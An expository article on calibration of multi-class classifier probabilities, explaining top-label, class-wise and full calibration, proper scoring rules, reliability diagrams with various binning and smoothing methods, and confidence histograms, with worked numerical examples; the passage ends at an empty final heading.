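# Calibration of class probabilities in multi-class classifiers: reliability diagrams, confidence histograms and overconfident likelihoods

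## What does it mean for class probabilities to be calibrated?

A multi-class classifier assigns an input to one of K classes, such as "cat", "dog" or "fox" for a photograph. Many classifiers also give each class a probability, and calibration makes it safe to use those probabilities when deciding whether to act on the answer. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the classes occur. For example, if it gives "dog" a probability of 70% on each of a thousand photographs, about seven hundred of them show dogs. Checking this takes many predictions, because a single fox that was given 70% "dog" could be one of the 30% of cases expected not to be dogs.

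The idea comes from weather forecasting, where Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler wrote in the 1970s about the "reliability" of forecasts and drew diagrams to check it. According to Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) in *Classifier Calibration*, Morris DeGroot and Stephen Fienberg showed in 1983 that a family of forecast scores splits into one part that measures calibration and another that measures how well the forecasts tell cases apart.

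### From latent scores to probabilities

Most of the classifiers that matter here produce their probabilities in two steps. The model first computes one unbounded number per class, the latent score (in a neural network, the logit). A fixed rule, the likelihood, then turns the K scores into K probabilities that add up to one. The commonest likelihood is the softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum:

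$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + e^{f_2} + \dots + e^{f_K}}$$

Suppose a model gives three classes the latent scores f_1 = 2, f_2 = 1 and f_3 = 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and dividing each by the sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the ranking the same but raises the first class's probability to 0.87. Adding 5 to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. The predicted class depends only on the order of the scores, while the probabilities depend on the gaps between them, so a model can consistently pick the right class even when its probabilities are badly off.

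The softmax is one of several possible likelihoods. In Gaussian process classification, the modeller places a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, on each class's latent score and then chooses a likelihood. *Nested Expectation Propagation for Gaussian Process Classification with a Multinomial Probit Likelihood* (2012) considers the softmax and the multinomial probit, which generalises the two-class probit model. Because the scores in such a model are uncertain, the final class probabilities average the likelihood over the plausible scores.

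### Three notions of calibration

The confidence of a prediction is the largest of its K probabilities, 0.67 in the first example above. It is always at least 1/K, because the K probabilities add up to one. The accuracy of a set of predictions is the share whose most probable class is the true class. A model is overconfident where its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and underconfident where its confidence is lower.

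*Top-label calibration* compares just these two. Write Y for the true class, Ŷ for the top class and P̂ for the confidence. Then for every level c:

$$P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid \hat{P} = c) = c$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explain in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that if a classifier is calibrated, 80 of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, should be correct.

*Class-wise calibration* takes each class separately. Among all inputs to which the model gives probability q for class k, whether or not k is the top class, a share q must belong to k:

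$$P(Y = k \mid p_k(X) = q) = q \quad \text{for every class } k$$

*Full calibration* looks at the whole vector of probabilities at once. Among the inputs that receive the same vector **q** = (q₁, …, q_K), the classes must occur in exactly those proportions:

$$P(Y = k \mid p(X) = \mathbf{q}) = q_k \quad \text{for every class } k$$

*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) illustrates full calibration with ten inputs that all receive the class probabilities (0.1, 0.2, 0.7). For the classifier to be fully calibrated, one of these inputs must belong to the first class, two to the second and seven to the third.

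The formulas differ mainly in the condition after the vertical bar, which determines whether the test groups predictions by the top probability, one class's probability, or all K probabilities together.

Papers use conflicting names for these kinds of calibration. Guo and colleagues called top-label calibration "perfect calibration", although a classifier can satisfy it without being fully calibrated. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) list several more conflicts in *Hierarchies of Calibration*. For example, a 2022 paper by Gupta and Ramdas uses "top-label calibration" for a stricter condition that also groups predictions by their top class. Resin and colleagues call the condition Guo and colleagues described "confidence calibration", and they call full calibration "auto-calibration".

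### How the three notions are ordered

Top-label calibration is a weak requirement. Suppose a model outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for every input, and the true class frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The model is top-label calibrated because its confidence is always 0.6 and its top class is correct 60% of the time. But it isn't class-wise calibrated, because it swaps the probabilities of the other two classes. For example, it gives class 2 a probability of 0.3 on every input, but only 10% of inputs belong to that class.

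A forecast can even pass the top-label test while naming the wrong class. Resin and colleagues give the example of a constant forecast of (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) where the true shares are (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The forecast passes because class 1 does occur 40% of the time, but always naming class 2 would be right half the time.

The lower entries of the probability vector can matter even when the top one is right. In *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019) imagine a car whose camera system gives 0.9 to "no creature" and the remaining 0.1 to "person" in one case and to "animal" in another. The confidence is the same in both cases, but the right way to drive may well differ because pedestrians and animals behave differently.

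Real networks also show this gap. Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond temperature scaling*, examined an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They corrected its overconfidence by temperature scaling, which divides all latent scores by one number fitted on held-out data. A test based on the expected calibration error (ECE), an average gap between confidence and accuracy, then gave a p-value of 0.017 for top-label calibration, which is not a rejection at the 1% level but would be at the usual 5% level. The class-wise version of the test rejected calibration with a p-value below 0.0001. For one class the stated probabilities missed the observed frequency in the same direction at every level, and for another class they erred the opposite way. Temperature scaling cannot correct both errors because it rescales all ten scores by the same number.

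Class-wise calibration is still weaker than full calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues constructed a three-class model with six equally common outputs. Each row below is one output. The first number in a cell is the probability the model gives the class, and the number in brackets is the class's true share among inputs that receive this output.

| Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (true 0.2) | 0.3 (true 0.2) | 0.6 (true 0.6) |
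| 0.1 (true 0.0) | 0.6 (true 0.7) | 0.3 (true 0.3) |
| 0.3 (true 0.2) | 0.1 (true 0.2) | 0.6 (true 0.6) |
| 0.3 (true 0.4) | 0.6 (true 0.5) | 0.1 (true 0.1) |
| 0.6 (true 0.7) | 0.1 (true 0.0) | 0.3 (true 0.3) |
| 0.6 (true 0.5) | 0.3 (true 0.4) | 0.1 (true 0.1) |

In the top two rows, the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.1. The true shares are 0.2 and 0.0, which average to the predicted 0.1. The errors cancel in the same way for every class at every predicted probability, so the model is class-wise calibrated. It also passes the top-label test, because its confidence is always 0.6 and the top class is right 60% of the time on average. But none of the six predicted vectors matches the true class shares. For example, when the model outputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), class 1 never occurs.

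It would be tidy if the three notions formed a ladder, and the main text of Silva Filho and colleagues' survey does describe them as increasingly strong. A footnote to the same passage takes this back with a counterexample of forty inputs in four groups of ten:

- output (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), with 4, 2 and 4 inputs in the three classes
- output (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), with 3, 4 and 3
- output (0.4, 0.6, 0.0), with 5, 5 and 0
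- output (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), with 2, 7 and 1

The probabilities are calibrated for each class. For example, class 1 gets 0.4 in the two middle groups and makes up 8 of those 20 inputs. The top-label test, however, separates the group where 0.4 is the highest probability from the group where another class gets 0.6. Twenty inputs have confidence 0.4, but the top class is correct for only 7 of them, or 35%. Resin and colleagues confirm that, in general, full calibration implies both classwise and top-label calibration, but neither of those implies the other.

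With two classes, class-wise and full calibration are equivalent. Top-label calibration is still weaker, as Resin and colleagues say, although Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues both write that it is equivalent too. A small example shows the difference. If a model gives (0.8, 0.2) to half its inputs and (0.2, 0.8) to the other half, and its top class is right 90% of the time in the first half and 70% in the second, then its overall accuracy is 80%. This matches its confidence of 0.8, but neither vector matches the actual class frequencies in its half.

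Full calibration also guarantees properties that the other two notions do not. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes several partial checks, which it calls lenses, and a fully calibrated model passes all of them. For example, one can merge classes into groups and test the groups' probabilities, or test whether the true class is among the k most likely as often as the model's probabilities imply.

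People settle for weaker tests than the full one mostly because they lack data. The top-label test requires one reliability diagram (a plot of observed accuracy against stated confidence), and the class-wise test requires one for each of the K classes. The full test requires enough inputs in every region of the space of probability vectors. Even counting only vectors whose entries are whole tenths, there are 66 for three classes and 92,378 for ten. The CIFAR-10 test set, which has ten classes, contains only 10,000 images.

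### Calibrated and useless

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Similarly, with any number of classes, a model that outputs the base rates (the overall class frequencies) for every input is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between inputs.

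Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove more generally that any summary of the input, however crude, yields a calibrated classifier if the classifier outputs the true class frequencies given that summary. A summary that keeps all the information in the input gives the best possible classifier, and one that keeps none gives the base-rate predictor. Summaries between these extremes give many other calibrated classifiers, which vary widely in usefulness.

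Some measures therefore reward both properties together. The negative log-likelihood (NLL), also known as log-loss or cross-entropy, averages minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. The Brier score averages the squared distance between the probability vector and a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For N inputs,

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_{i,y_i} \qquad\qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{i,k} - y_{i,k})^2$$

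where p with subscripts i and k is the probability of class k for input i, and y_i is the true class, which the Brier formula writes as zeros and a one. Lower is better for both. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that on average only the true probabilities achieve the best score. Accuracy has no such property, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, points out, because it depends only on which class comes top.

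NLL is proper even though it uses only the probability assigned to the class that occurred. On a single input of class 1, (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) get the same score, but their averages over many inputs can differ. If the true shares are (0.8, 0.2, 0), the second class occurs a fifth of the time, and the average NLL is 0.50 for the first vector and 0.64 for the second.

Silva Filho and colleagues illustrate both properties with a small test set of ten inputs and three classes. The model outputs (0.9, 0.1, 0) on four inputs, of which three belong to class 1 and one to class 2. It outputs (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) on the other six, of which one belongs to class 1, three to class 2 and two to class 3. The model is overconfident in both groups. The table compares its scores with those of three alternatives; the base-rate row follows from the same ten inputs.

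| Predictor | Brier score | Part due to miscalibration | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model as it stands | 0.71 | 0.19 | 1.12 |
| Base rates (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for every input | 0.64 | 0 | 1.05 |
| The model with its two vectors corrected | 0.52 | 0 | 0.83 |
| True probabilities given the features | 0.45 | 0 | 0.64 |

Predicting the base rates gives better results than the model on both scores. The model separates the inputs into two usefully different groups, but its wrong probabilities worsen the scores more than the separation improves them. Replacing each of its two vectors with the observed shares makes the model score better than the base rates.

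Ranking classifiers by calibration alone can be badly misleading. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared 21 classifiers, including a base-rate predictor, on two-class problems with tabular data. The base-rate predictor ranked first on a calibration index related to ECE, with an average rank of 3.16. On NLL, they name only three models that tended to do worse than it, all at the bottom of the table.

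The NLL and the Brier score differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If a model gives the true class a probability of zero, the NLL is infinite, and one such input makes the average infinite too. The Brier score of one input never exceeds 2. Neither score measures calibration alone, since a calibrated model can still score poorly if it separates cases poorly. Vaicenavicius and colleagues note that different scoring rules can also rank the same models differently.

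### Class overlap and uncertainty about the model

Even the best row of that table has a Brier score of 0.45. Two of the ten inputs have identical features, but one belongs to class 1 and the other to class 2, so no model given only those features can be both certain and correct about both inputs. This is called class overlap, where the same input can belong to different classes. Valdenegro-Toro classifies it as data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, and lists noisy sensors and disagreement among annotators as typical causes. More examples of the same kind do not remove the overlap, but a new measurement might if it separated the two inputs.

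The rest of the model's Brier score, 0.26 out of 0.71, comes from the distance between its probabilities and the true ones. This distance can arise because the model was trained on too little data or has the wrong form. Such uncertainty about the model itself, called "epistemic", shrinks with more data. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat. It does passably on dogs but fails on many cats, and more pictures of cats would help.

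Where classes overlap, a calibrated model that uses all the available features must give intermediate probabilities, however much data it receives. Some likelihoods don't allow this. On small artificial datasets with three overlapping classes, *Multi-Class Gaussian Process Classification Made Conjugate* (2019) found that the robust-max likelihood, which gives nearly all the probability to the class with the highest latent score, produced only probabilities close to 0 or 1.

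A calibrated probability of 0.6 can arise because the classes overlap at that input or because the model has grouped together inputs that a better model could tell apart, and the probability alone does not distinguish the two cases. For example, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, whether the rain is pure chance or could be predicted with a barometer.

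## How is a reliability diagram built for more than two classes?

A reliability diagram plots how often a model is right against how confident it is. It grew out of tables that weather forecasters kept. Silva Filho and colleagues reproduce one from 1920, in which Hallenbeck sorted 123 rain forecasts into ten ranges of stated probability and counted the rainy outcomes in each. In the 40–49% range, for example, rain followed 8 of 15 forecasts.

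A classifier with K classes gives K probabilities per input, so building a reliability diagram requires choosing which of them to plot. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, the most common choice is the confidence, which is the probability of the top class. This reduces the K-class problem to the yes-or-no question of whether the top class was the true one.

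### The construction, step by step

1. Run the trained model on held-out data, meaning labelled examples that played no part in training. A large network can classify nearly all its training examples correctly, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to new inputs.
2. For each input i, record the top class, its confidence p̂ᵢ, and a mark rᵢ that equals 1 if the top class is the true class and 0 if it isn't.
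3. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, and sort the predictions into them by confidence.
4. For each bin B that contains any predictions, compute the mean confidence and the accuracy:

$$\text{conf}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \hat{p}_i \qquad\qquad \text{acc}(B) = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} r_i$$

where |B| is the number of predictions in the bin.

5. Plot one point per bin, with conf(B) on the horizontal axis and acc(B) on the vertical axis, and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal.

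Guo and colleagues use M bins of width 1/M. Each bin includes its upper edge but not its lower one, so with ten bins, a confidence of exactly 0.5 goes into the bin from 0.4 to 0.5. They note that acc(B) is an unbiased estimate of the chance that a prediction in that range of confidence is correct. If the model is top-label calibrated, the points should therefore lie on the diagonal, apart from random scatter.

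Step 2 does not cover ties for the highest probability, as when a model outputs (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Resin and colleagues treat the tied classes as a joint prediction with probability 0.8 and count it as correct if the true class is either of them. Ties are rare in neural networks but common in small decision trees and in forecasts that average a few votes.

The table below applies the five steps to 1,000 predictions of an invented three-class model, using bins of width 0.1. The last column is the accuracy minus the mean confidence.

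| Confidence | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 50 | 0.37 | 20 | 0.40 | +0.03 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 100 | 0.45 | 44 | 0.44 | −0.01 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 100 | 0.55 | 52 | 0.52 | −0.03 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 100 | 0.65 | 58 | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 64 | 0.64 | −0.11 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 150 | 0.86 | 108 | 0.72 | −0.14 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 400 | 0.97 | 340 | 0.85 | −0.12 |

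The model is roughly calibrated at low confidence and overconfident at high confidence. The leftmost point, at (0.37, 0.40), lies slightly above the diagonal because 20 of its 50 predictions were correct, compared with the 18.5 expected from a mean confidence of 0.37. The next two points lie just below the diagonal, 1 and 3 correct answers short out of 100, which could easily be chance. The shortfall then grows to 7 out of 100 at a confidence of 0.65, 11 out of 100 at 0.75, and 21 out of 150 at 0.86. The rightmost point is a little closer to the diagonal than its neighbour, but it represents 400 predictions, of which 340 were correct, compared with the 388 expected from their mean confidence.

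The table has no rows below 0.3 because confidence is never below 1/K, which is 1/3 for any three-class model. The bin from 0.3 to 0.4 can therefore only contain confidences from 1/3 upwards. With two classes the left half of the diagram is empty, while with a hundred classes the confidence could in principle fall to 0.01. An empty bin should get no point, because a point drawn at accuracy zero would look like severe overconfidence at a confidence level the model never produces.

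### Which side of the diagonal is which

When accuracy is on the vertical axis, a point below the diagonal means the model is overconfident at that confidence level, and a point above it means it is underconfident. Some authors swap the axes, which reverses this, so the axis labels are the first thing to check. Guo and colleagues draw the accuracy of each bin as a bar and mark its distance from the diagonal in red. The review of calibration metrics describes the bar version as slightly more common but recommends a line through the points because it is easier to inspect.

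Silva Filho and colleagues suggest reading such a plot horizontally, since the modeller controls the probabilities but not the observed frequencies. The point at (0.86, 0.72) is then too far to the right, and a correction should replace confidences of about 0.86 with about 0.72. Most people read the plot vertically and would say that the point is too low.

Older diagrams put each marker at the centre of its bin, which can be up to half the bin's width away from the mean prediction. Silva Filho and colleagues show how misleading this can be in a yes-or-no problem with two bins split at 0.5. A model gives probability 0 to four cases, one of which is positive, and probability 1 to four others, three of which are positive. The observed frequencies, 0.25 and 0.75, match the bin centres, so a badly overconfident model appears perfectly calibrated. Placing the markers at the mean predictions, 0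 and 1, makes the error obvious. The difference is smaller in narrow bins. In the 1,000-prediction example, centring the last marker at 0.95 would shrink its gap from 0.12 to 0.10.

### One diagram per class

A top-label diagram combines all the classes and uses only the largest probability for each input. To check class-wise calibration, one can take the one-vs-rest approach and draw a separate diagram for each class, treating that class as "yes" and all the others together as "no". Every input appears in all K diagrams. The horizontal axis shows the predicted probability of the diagram's own class, even if another class has a higher probability, so points can lie all the way down to 0.

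Silva Filho and colleagues work through a small example with 30 inputs, ten from each of three classes, and bins of width 0.2. In the table below, "2 of 7 (0.77)" means that seven inputs received a probability in that range, with a mean of 0.77, and that two of them belonged to the class. In the last column, the first number is the number of correct predictions.

| Stated probability | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Top class |
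|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 2 of 11 (0.10) | 5 of 15 (0.10) | 4 of 11 (0.10) | none |
| 0.2–0.4 | 3 of 7 (0.35) | 4 of 12 (0.35) | 2 of 11 (0.35) | 3 of 7 (0.38) |
| 0.4–0.6 | 1 of 3 (0.57) | 1 of 3 (0.57) | 1 of 4 (0.55) | 3 of 10 (0.56) |
| 0.6–0.8 | 2 of 7 (0.77) | none | 3 of 4 (0.72) | 5 of 11 (0.75) |
| 0.8–1.0 | 2 of 2 (0.95) | none | none | 2 of 2 (0.95) |

In the 0.6–0.8 row, the top-label diagram shows an accuracy of 45% at a mean confidence of 0.75. A probability above one half is always the largest, so these 11 predictions are the 7 for class 1 and the 4 for class 3. The class diagrams show that the overconfidence is all in class 1, which occurs in 2 of 7 cases, while class 3 occurs in 3 of 4 and is close to the diagonal.

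Class 2 has a different problem. It makes up exactly a third of the inputs in each of its three bins, so its diagram is a horizontal line, and the model's probability for class 2 says nothing about whether an input belongs to it. The top-label diagram gives no hint of this. It also ignores the low probabilities that the model gave class 2 on 15 of the inputs, although 5 of those inputs belonged to it. (With so few inputs per bin, these numbers illustrate the method and would prove little about a real model.)

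Class diagrams are read differently from top-label diagrams. A point below the diagonal means that the model gives the class too high a probability, which is not the same as overconfidence. A model that is overconfident about a class gives it probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1. Its points lie above the diagonal on the left, where the class occurs more often than predicted, and below it on the right.

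This method produces K diagrams instead of one, and with a thousand classes few readers will study them all. Averaging them into a single plot saves space, but errors in opposite directions can cancel. In *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection for documents that can carry several labels. Earlier work put the predictions for all labels into shared bins, so an overconfident label could hide an underconfident one.

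A compromise is to assess only the confidence in the top label, but draw a separate diagram for each predicted class. Resin and colleagues call this a check of class-wise confidence calibration. It also takes at least K diagrams for K classes, and each uses only part of the data.

### Diagrams of the whole probability vector

A diagram of full calibration would have to sort the inputs by all K probabilities at once. If every probability is rounded to a whole tenth, a grid for K classes has as many cells as there are ways to share out ten tenths among K classes:

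$$\binom{K+9}{10}$$

This gives the earlier counts of 66 cells for three classes and 92,378 for ten. A thousand predictions would put about 15 in each of the 66 cells on average, which is too few to estimate three frequencies well. With ten classes, ten thousand predictions would average about one for every nine cells. Real predictions also cluster heavily, and Silva Filho and colleagues expect most cells to be empty when there are many classes.

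The result is also hard to plot. With three classes, each probability vector is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty in one class. Vaicenavicius and colleagues divide the triangle into bins and draw an arrow in each, from the average prediction to the observed class frequencies. Calibrated predictions give very short arrows, and the direction of a long arrow shows which class the model underestimates. Four classes require a tetrahedron, and five or more require more than three dimensions. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, they merged the classes into three groups, which gives a readable triangle but doesn't show miscalibration between classes in the same group.

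### Equal-width and equal-count bins

Equal-width bins are simple and make diagrams of different models easy to compare, but they can hold very different numbers of predictions. In the 1,000-prediction example, the lowest occupied bin has 50 and the highest has 400. Equal-count binning, also called frequency or adaptive binning, sorts the predictions by confidence and divides them into groups of equal size.

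With ten groups of 100, the 50 least confident predictions would share a bin with 50 from the 0.4–0.5 range, and the 400 predictions above 0.9 would spread over four bins. The diagram could then show whether the shortfall in accuracy comes mainly from predictions made at 0.92 or at 0.99, which the single point at (0.97, 0.85) cannot show. However, it would give less detail wherever predictions are scarce.

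Equal-width and equal-count bins both work poorly for rare classes. Henning and colleagues examined the assignment of medical codes to clinical notes, where any one code applies to very few notes. Equal-width bins left several bins with only a handful of notes. With equal-count bins, nearly all the bins were close to zero, and one very wide bin held every case where the model assigned the code. They therefore bin probabilities below 0.5 separately from those at 0.5 and above, with the same number of bins on each side and at least five predictions in each bin. Because the bin widths then vary so much, they plot the bin's number on the horizontal axis instead of its mean confidence, so the usual diagonal no longer applies.

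Neither scheme determines how many bins to use, and that number can change the diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams differ drastically, and one has a sharp upward spike caused by a sparsely filled bin. The set is small, covering one summer, but they report that such instability can also occur in large datasets. Equal-count bins don't prevent this instability, typically because many forecasts share the same value and a bin edge falls on it. *Calibrate* (2022), which presents an interactive tool for inspecting classifiers, also shows that the number of bins and the binning strategy can change a diagram drastically.

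### Isotonic diagrams

Dimitriadis and colleagues propose a method called CORP, which determines the bins from the data. It assumes only that a higher stated probability never goes with a lower true frequency. It then uses isotonic regression, which fits the non-decreasing curve closest to the outcomes.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this curve. For example, six predictions might have confidences 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. The algorithm goes through the outcomes in order and merges neighbours whenever the values fall. The second and third outcomes, 1 and 0, are out of order, so it replaces both with their average, 1/2. The fourth outcome, 0, is below 1/2, so it joins the group, and the average of the three drops to 1/3. The fitted values are now 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1 and 1, which never fall, so the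 algorithm stops.

Each run of equal values forms a horizontal segment when plotted against confidence. The segment works like a bin, with the observed frequency as its height. In the Niamey data, one segment covers all of a 52-member weather model's forecasts from 9/52 to 20/52 (roughly 17% to 38%), and it rained after 12.5% of them. The next segment runs from about 40% to 81%, with rain after 48.1%. The data determine these boundaries, so anyone who repeats the analysis will get the same ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues also show that no other bins would make the corrected forecasts better if the curve is not allowed to fall.

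The method was designed for yes-or-no events, so it applies directly to whether the top class was correct, and Resin and colleagues recommend it for that purpose.

The assumption of a rising curve is usually reasonable and removes spikes caused by noise, but it also prevents the diagram from showing a real dip. In the 30-input example, top-label accuracy falls from 3 of 7 to 3 of 10 between the first two occupied bins. If applied to those bins, the algorithm would merge them into a flat stretch at 6 of 17, or 35%. A long flat stretch is therefore a warning. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) points out that any violation of the assumption produces horizontal segments, which indicate a lack of reliability.

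### Smoothed diagrams

Kernel smoothing replaces the bins with a moving weighted average. To estimate the accuracy at a confidence t, it averages the outcomes of all predictions and gives the most weight to those with confidence near t:

$$\hat{\mu}(t) = \frac{\sum_i w_\sigma(t, \hat{p}_i)\, r_i}{\sum_i w_\sigma(t, \hat{p}_i)}$$

The weight w follows a bell curve whose width is σ, the bandwidth. With σ = 0.05 and t = 0.80, a prediction at 0.85 counts about 61% as much as one at 0.80, and one at 0.90 counts about 14% as much. A small bandwidth gives a jagged curve, and a large one flattens real features.

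The idea predates *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024), which mainly added a rule for choosing the bandwidth and a proof that the resulting measure of miscalibration behaves well. The rule makes the bandwidth proportional to the reported calibration error, so a badly miscalibrated model gets a smoother curve. The method also folds the part of the bell curve that extends beyond 0 or 1 back into the range. This reduces distortion at the edges, which matters for classifiers that make many predictions close to 1. Błasiok and Nakkiran developed the method for two classes but note that it also covers the top-label question.

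A smoothed curve can fall as well as rise, so it can show a dip that an isotonic curve would flatten, but it turns a sudden jump in accuracy into a gradual slope. It also has a value at confidences where there are hardly any predictions, so Błasiok and Nakkiran draw the line thicker where there are more predictions.

### What software and recent papers use

Free software exists for all of these diagrams. PyCalib, the Python library that Silva Filho and colleagues wrote for their survey, draws binned diagrams for the confidence or for each class. Ray and Srivastava (2026) report in *VOLTA* that Calzone, another Python package, adds error bars and a choice of binning schemes. Dimitriadis and Jordan (2022) published the R package *reliabilitydiag* for the isotonic version. Błasiok and Nakkiran's Python package, relplot, draws smoothed diagrams. It can also draw binned ones, but its page on PyPI,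 the Python package index, marks these as "not recommended" and included only for comparison.

Bins are still widely used. In *Socrates Loss*, Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues (2026) use Guo and colleagues' equal-width bins to compare ways of training image classifiers. *Multiclass Calibration Assessment and Recalibration of Probability Predictions* (2026) uses ten bins to compare an image classifier before and after correction. *Conformal Prediction Assessment* (2026) prefers equal-count bins and warns that the error computed from them depends heavily on the binning scheme. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) draws one diagram per class from 310 validation examples, with adaptive bins and a smooth curve through the points. After recalibration, the curves follow the diagonal more closely, especially for the rarest class.

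Other papers also use smoothed diagrams, though not always with the automatic bandwidth. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, draws its diagrams with relplot but fixes the bandwidth σ at 0.05. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) sets σ to 0.1 and finds that the smoothed diagram mostly agrees with the binned one.

Even when smoothed, a top-label diagram leaves out the probabilities of all classes but the predicted one. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which uses relplot to measure calibration on pulse signals from optical sensors, notes this limitation of the smoothed error.

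## What does a confidence histogram add to the diagram?

A confidence histogram shows how many predictions fall at each level of confidence. A reliability diagram leaves out these counts, so it cannot show how many of a model's predictions are calibrated, as Guo and colleagues point out. They print the histogram above the diagram.

### Building the histogram

The histogram uses the same held-out predictions and bins as the diagram. The bar for bin B has height |B|/N, the bin's share of all N predictions, so the heights add up to one. Two vertical lines mark the mean confidence and the overall accuracy on the horizontal axis.

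For the 1,000 predictions of the three-class model in the last section, the bars from left to right are 5%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, 15% and 40%. The mean confidence is 0.776. The model got 686 predictions right, so the accuracy line stands at 0.686. It lies to the left of the confidence line, which means the model is overconfident overall, by 0.09. (The bar that the accuracy line happens to cross has no significance.)

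The distance between the lines is the average of the bins' gaps, weighted by the heights of the bars:

$$\text{mean confidence} - \text{accuracy} = \sum_{B} \frac{|B|}{N}\,\big(\text{conf}(B) - \text{acc}(B)\big)$$

In the example, the model got about 90 fewer predictions right than its confidences implied, and the top bin accounts for 48 of them.

Gaps in opposite directions cancel in this sum. Suppose a model makes half its predictions at confidence 0.6, of which 70% are right, and half at 0.9, of which 80% are right. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 0.75, so the two lines coincide, although confidence is off by 0.10 in each half. The ECE avoids this by averaging the absolute gaps with the same weights, which gives 0.10 here.

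Some recent papers combine the histogram and the reliability diagram in one plot. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, for example, draws the histogram in grey within the diagram and marks the mean confidence and accuracy with a black cross. For the three-class model, the cross would lie at (0.776, 0.686), below the diagonal.

The histogram's bars can be computed without labels, but the accuracy line and the reliability diagram require them. Snell and Zemel (2020), in *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes*, used such histograms to compare likelihoods before any training. They drew 50,000 random sets of latent scores for five classes, applied each likelihood, and plotted the distribution of the largest class probability. These histograms show how readily a likelihood produces high confidence, but not whether that confidence would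 be justified on real data.

### What the diagram hides

A reliability diagram gives every occupied bin one point or bar, whether it holds 5 predictions or 5,000. Suppose one bin holds 5 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.45, and 4 of them are right. Its point sits at 0.80, far above the diagonal, but the model got only about two more right than expected. Suppose another bin holds 5,000 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90. Its point is just below the diagonal, so most readers will look at the other point first, but here the model made 250 more mistakes than its confidence implied.

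In one extreme case, Guo and colleagues recalibrated a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with a method that averages over many possible binnings. This left an ECE of 0.54%, but in the worst bin, confidence and accuracy differed by 72.64 percentage points. That bin's gap, multiplied by its share of the predictions, cannot exceed the ECE, so the bin held at most 75 of the 10,000 test images. Without a histogram, its gap would be the most conspicuous feature of the diagram.

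*An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also warns that sparsely filled bins can make a diagram misleading. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, call it a "common pitfall" to leave out a plot of where the confidences lie. They compared two ways of correcting an image classifier. One looked worse in the ordinary diagram at confidences around 0.2, but it made hardly any predictions there, so they did not consider this a major problem.

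Giving little weight to bins with few samples is reasonable for judging a model's overall performance. But if a clinic sends only low-confidence cases to a doctor, a bin with few samples at the low end may matter most, and the clinic needs more data in that bin before it can judge the model.

Weather and climate forecasters use similar combined plots. *Skill and reliability of seasonal forecasts for the Chinese energy sector* (2017) places a histogram, which it calls a sharpness diagram, below each reliability diagram, and notes that the two together completely describe the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes. For a classifier, a reader can therefore use the two plots to work out how common confident mistakes are. In the three-class example, 40% of predictions are in the top bin and 15% of those are wrong, so 6% of all predictions are mistakes made with a confidence above 0.9.

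*On the reliability of Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (2013) instead makes the size of each point proportional to the number of forecasts in its bin. This avoids the need for a second plot, though bar heights are easier to compare than point areas. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) generally adds a histogram to its isotonic curves, which have no fixed bins in which to count forecasts.

### Reading the two plots together

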